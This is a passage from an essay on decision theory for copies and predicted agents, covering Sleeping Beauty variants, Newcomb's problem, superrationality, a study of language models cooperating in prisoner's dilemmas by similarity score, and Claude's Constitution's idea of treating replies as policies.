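The formula makes Beauty a thirder in one version of her problem and a halfer in another. In both, a quantum coin toss produces a heads branch and a tails branch, each with weight 1/2. In the first version, she wakes twice in the tails branch. The three wakings each have weight 1/2, so heads gets 1/2 ÷ 3/2 = 1/3. In the second, the tails branch splits into two branches of weight 1/4, and she wakes once in each. The three wakings now have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so heads gets 1/2.

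The stakes differ in the same way. Suppose she can accept the 12/10 bet on heads at each waking:

| What happens after tails | Confidence in heads on waking | Value of always accepting |
|---|---|---|
| She wakes twice in one branch | 1/3 | 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 20 = −4 |
| The branch splits and she wakes once in each part | 1/2 | 1/2 × 12 − 1/4 × 10 − 1/4 × 10 = +1 |

If she wakes twice in one branch, she bears both losses, 20 in total. If the branch splits, each successor loses only 10, and the two share the weight that a single successor would have had. A causal reasoner who uses the formula refuses the first bet and accepts the second, which matches the best policy in both cases. A branch counter refuses the second bet too, because she weights the three branches equally and calculates an average of (12 − 10 − 10)/3, or about −2.67.

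So Peter Lewis's second coin toss is a good description of the version in which tails splits, but not of the original experiment. (Copies within a branch who keep their own winnings also have to decide whether to value the total or the average, as in the incubator. The weights don't settle that question.)

### Paying for a successor in another branch

Suppose that Omega tosses a quantum coin and asks you for 100 in the tails branch. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 4,950, the same as with an ordinary coin. An updateless agent pays in both cases, so it doesn't matter to her whether the heads branch is real.

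It can matter to someone who refused to pay because the only person who could have gained never existed. If the other branches are real, that person does exist, remembers the same childhood as you, and has 10,000 provided Omega predicted that you would pay. Even Price's concerns about fairness needn't count against the policy of paying, since he thinks one might reasonably accept small sacrifices by most successors to ensure that one of them gains a great deal.

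But Greaves's account of care doesn't imply that you should help this person. It concerns what Alice owes her successors before the measurement. Afterwards, the successor who sees "up" and the one who sees "down" are both continuous with Alice, but neither is a future self of the other. Similarly, the person in the heads branch is more like your twin than a later stage of you. You may care about your twin, but that further preference doesn't follow from the argument for valuing bets by weight.

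A weak preference would be enough. If the branches have equal weight and you care about your twin's money more than 1% as much as your own, a gain of 10,000 there outweighs a loss of 100 here. If you are only 20% confident that many worlds is true, you would have to care more than 5% as much.

However, caring about her twin doesn't give a causal reasoner a reason to pay. The branches no longer affect each other, and Omega has already made its prediction, so handing over 100 now can't affect the twin. An evidential reasoner who cares about her twin should pay, because her paying is strong evidence that the twin was rewarded. With an ordinary coin she would have refused, because there would have been no twin to reward. *Counterfactual Mugging* says the updateless reason to pay is that your decision influences both branches, but a causal reasoner will deny that it influences the other one.

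Diachronic consistency doesn't settle the matter either. Wallace's axiom applies to plans that begin with the same act and differ only in what the successors do later. Omega's prediction comes before your choice and depends on your policy, so the plan to pay and the plan to refuse don't begin the same way. If we hold the prediction fixed, refusing leaves more money in the tails branch and changes nothing in the heads branch, so you would have preferred refusing before the toss too. The axiom was designed for bets in which each successor's choice affects only her own branch.

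Treating the other branch as real can lead you to act against the best policy. Suppose heads has a weight of only 1/1,000. Before the toss, paying is worth 10 − 99.9 = −89.9, so you should plan to refuse. But if you agree with Price that low weight doesn't make someone's welfare matter less, once you are in the tails branch you may think that your twin's 10,000 is well worth your 100. To agree with the earlier plan, you have to care about your twin and also discount that care by weight.

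If Omega uses an unknown digit of pi instead of a quantum coin, the result is the same in every branch, so there is no twin to help. Someone who pays only to help a real person in another branch should then keep the 100.

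## Which other deciders count as instances of the same policy?

Your twin in the heads branch shares your past and your way of thinking, but has seen a different result and faces a different situation. Most earlier cases were simpler because the instances had the same information, so a single policy plainly covered them all. Whether one policy covers every decider is less clear when copies see different things, or when the other decider is only similar to you or exists inside a predictor's computer.

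### The same person in a different room

Suppose Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, forgetting Monday in between, and two coin tosses decide the colours of her rooms. The first decides whether Monday's room is white or black. The second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's, which means black if Monday's was white and white if it was black.

In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015), a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet on "grey" before the experiment, then a bet on "opposite" whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

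| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in a white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

When she wakes in a white room, three sequences of rooms are still possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. They are equally likely, and halfers and thirders can agree on this because each sequence contains two wakings and one white room. She should therefore give "opposite" probability 2/3. A causal reasoner values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it.

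An evidential reasoner notices that black and white rooms are symmetric, so if she accepts the bet in a white room, she can be confident that she also accepts in a black one. She values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys the bet in rooms of either colour. She also bought the first bet, which had an expected value of 1, so she loses 2 whatever happens.

Before the experiment, she could have calculated that always accepting the second bet is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Accepting it in white rooms only, or in black rooms only, is worth −1.5. The best policy is to take the first bet and refuse the second. An agent who evaluates whole policies by the odds she held before the experiment avoids the Dutch book, even if she is certain that her white-room and black-room choices always match.

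The evidential reasoner goes wrong because she weighs her black-room bets using probabilities that apply only in the white room. A black-room bet loses money only in the sequence black then grey, which she has ruled out by seeing white, so all the black-room bets she still considers possible win.

Beauty could avoid this by treating her choice as evidence only about wakings with exactly the same information, as the definition of an EDT equilibrium does. Conitzer finds this hard to justify. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. A brain examination might show that Beauty uses different parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones, in which case her choices could be independent. But it could equally show that the colour has no influence on how she decides.

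The link can also be imperfect. Suppose she thinks her choice in the other room matches her present one with probability r, whatever she does now. Accepting is then better than refusing by 12r − 8, so she accepts the bet whenever r is above 2/3.

Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss. Two women who think alike share a bank account, and each wakes only in a room of her own colour. Half the time both wake, and the other half only one does. Each considers the other's likely choice, and together they are certain to lose 2. Conitzer is more cautious about calling a pair of people irrational, but points out that these two want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

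### Playing against your copy

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Sue are embezzlers who can't communicate. Each has arranged for their employer to pay the other 1,000,000. At the last moment, each can replace that payment with 1,000 to herself. They each get 1,000,000 if neither does this and 1,000 if both do.

In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that players in this position should cooperate. They face the same problem, so if there is a rational answer, both will find it. Each can therefore ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently and compare only the payoff if both cooperate (1,000,000) with the payoff if both defect (1,000). He called this reasoning superrationality.

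A causal reasoner replies that Alice has no influence over Sue's payment, so Alice gets 1,000 more by paying herself, whatever Sue does. Neal adds that if embezzlers are paired at random from a large population, those who cooperate end up 1,000 poorer on average than those who don't. Cooperators can come out ahead if the population contains groups with different habits and everyone is paired within her own group. But they then do well because they belong to a cooperative group, which they didn't choose.

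Hofstadter's argument is more convincing if Sue is an exact copy of Alice. If the two follow the same procedure and neither chooses at random, they can't choose differently, so neither can take advantage of the other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues therefore regard cooperation between identical AI agents as rational in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A causal reasoner would still defect, like the player in Schwarz's game who opens her box against a clone. But someone who had to choose a single policy for both copies, and wished either of them well, would choose cooperation.

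Ordinary similarity gives Alice much weaker reasons. In Neal's example, Alice first thinks that Sue will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating raises this to p + δ, and defecting lowers it to p − δ. An evidential reasoner cooperates if 2δ × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, so δ only has to exceed 0.0005. If Alice starts out equally unsure either way, δ stays above 0.0005 until she has about as much evidence as she would get from watching 1,000 similar people choose, half of whom cooperated.

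If Alice knows for certain that each member of the population independently cooperates with some fixed probability, her own choice gives her no evidence about Sue's. The correlation has disappeared because Alice has learned more, although Sue is as similar to her as before. This makes correlation an odd test of whether two people are instances of the same policy.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, argues that if Alice and Sue share a process of deliberation, Alice can't break the link by noticing which way she is inclined, because Alice learns where the process leads only by reaching a decision. Until then, she has to treat either choice as a sign of what Sue will do.

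### How the predictor works

Newcomb's problem replaces the other player with a predictor. If the predictor is right with probability R, an evidential reasoner values taking only the opaque box at 1,000,000R and taking both at 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), so she takes only the opaque box when R is above 0.5005. A causal reasoner usually takes both, however accurate the predictor is. Neal argues that the right answer depends on how the predictor works.

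A real predictor could sort people into groups and record what each group usually does. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, reading and diet. If the two groups also tend to choose differently in Newcomb's problem, a predictor with access to church membership lists or library records could predict their choices much better than chance. Someone who takes both boxes should then expect the opaque one to be empty. But the predictor has studied only people like her, and the prediction would have been the same if she alone had chosen differently. Neal therefore says she should take both boxes.

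To support this, Neal describes a predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people in the population do. Either everyone finds a million in the opaque box or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with 1,000 more than those who take one. Yet anyone who considers herself typical expects to find the million if she takes one box, because her choice is evidence that most people do the same.

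The philosopher John Pollock gave a related argument. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene, and you could test which variant you have. Whatever the result, you would then take both boxes, so it seems you should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that these are different decisions, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box only if you haven't taken the test. Anyone who insists that this makes no difference is assuming that evidential reasoning is wrong. Still, if the prediction depends only on your gene, no other decider is following your policy, and a planner who counts only a policy's effects would tell you to take both boxes.

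Neal thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, you might be the simulated chooser yourself, as in Cooper and colleagues' version of the problem. Taking one box costs the real chooser 1,000 if you are real, and gains her 1,000,000 if you are simulated. If the two possibilities are equally likely, its expected advantage is

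1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 499,500,

so even a causal reasoner takes one box. For an evidential reasoner the advantage is 999,000R, because she also counts what the other chooser is likely to do. With a perfect simulation this is exactly twice the causal figure.

The result depends on Neal's assumptions. If simulations aren't conscious, you know you are real, and Neal would treat the simulation like a prediction from categories. If finding out that you were simulated would make you stop caring about the real chooser, you should decide as if you were real.

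Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If every instance takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³. The best policy is to take one box about 99.98% of the time, which earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal says this refutes the idea that the real and simulated people are a single person who must always choose alike. They can still follow a single policy, as the absentminded driver does when he tosses a separate coin at each intersection.

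With three simulations, the instances can fail to coordinate. If each expects the others to take both boxes, it also takes both, because no single simulation can change the majority, and the real chooser leaves with 1,000. With only one simulation, an instance would take one box whatever it expected the other to do.

### How similar is similar enough?

Meulemans and colleagues describe how agents can come to resemble each other through a common origin, like organisms that share genes or AI systems built on the same base model, or by independently reaching similar solutions to a problem. They measure similarity by how much information one agent's policy provides about another's, or by how much shorter a joint description of both programs can be than two separate ones. These measures don't require identical code, and they can capture more than a single score would.

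But an agent can resemble different people in different respects. In an example of Neal's, you are both tolerant and conscientious, and you are deciding whether to vote for a liberal candidate. Conscientious people tend to make the same decision as you about whether to vote, but most of them support the conservative. Your voting is therefore a sign that more of your opponents will vote too, so an evidential reasoner who cares only about who wins would stay at home. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. If the other voters had been copies of you who shared your politics, the same reasoning would have favoured voting.

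Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose treating similarity as a matter of degree. They start with a policy that all the players share and give each pair of players a number b, the probability that if one of them switches to another policy, the other makes the same switch. The shared policy is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching, given that others may switch with her. This is an ordinary equilibrium when b is 0 for every pair, and the best policy they could all share when b is 1 for every pair.

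Suppose two players get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets nothing. If both are cooperating and one switches to defection, let b be the probability that the other switches too. The expected payoff from switching is then b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b. Cooperation is stable when b is above 1/2, because this payoff is then less than 2.

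Small differences matter more in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium falls short of the best shared policy by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of a player's payoff range, where n is the number of players. If b = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of the range with two players and at most about 37% with ten.

The proposal doesn't settle how near-copies should choose, because some games have no equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1. A causal reasoner would also reject the proposal, since the similarity might be only a correlation. Kundu and colleagues accept this and offer their theory mainly as a description of how language models behave.

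A similarity score also leaves unclear what the other player does when she isn't matching you. Suppose you learn that she makes the same choice as you with probability s. If she defects whenever she isn't matching you, cooperating is worth 2s to you and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate when s is above 1/2. If she instead does the opposite, defecting is worth 3 − 2s, and you should cooperate only when s is above 3/4. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the reasoning of language models, though the first was much more common.

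### One program, many instances

Software provides literal examples of one policy with many instances. Tewolde and colleagues say it can be useful to treat all the runs of a program as a single agent. They mention a driving assistant that takes over whenever the driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about the driver, so it can't tell whether it is taking over for the first time or the tenth.

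Runs of the same program may work for different users, so they can have different goals and end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues point out that exact copies are also rare in practice, because the two agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. The researchers therefore tested how language models respond to different degrees of similarity.

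In one experiment, nine models played a one-off prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model gave ten answers at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80% |
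| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

In their written reasoning, the models mostly aimed at the best result for themselves and rarely mentioned the joint result. At high scores, many gave arguments like Hofstadter's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100%.

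The researchers then told five of the models what the score was based on. Whether it was moral judgements, exam questions or personality tests made little difference. When told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. So a high score can lead a model to cooperate even when it provides no real evidence about the other player.

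The researchers also calculated real scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers. When the scores were based on moral questions, the models achieved about 72% of the gain from full cooperation. They almost always defected when the scores were based on a very hard exam, where their answers differed much more.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and the company uses it in training (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask this are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so it is probably fine to answer. But some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse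 even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. Anthropic therefore describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

If each conversation has separate effects, choosing a policy and choosing a single reply lead to the same decision. Suppose a reply is worth 1 to each of 999 honest users and does harm H through the one remaining user. The policy of answering is worth 999 − H, and answering a single unknown user is worth a thousandth of that on average. Imagining the thousand users then mainly helps Claude remember who else might be asking.

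The policy matters more when the effects of separate conversations combine. Anthropic warns that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. Anthropic also suggests thinking in terms of policies when a user may have split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless.
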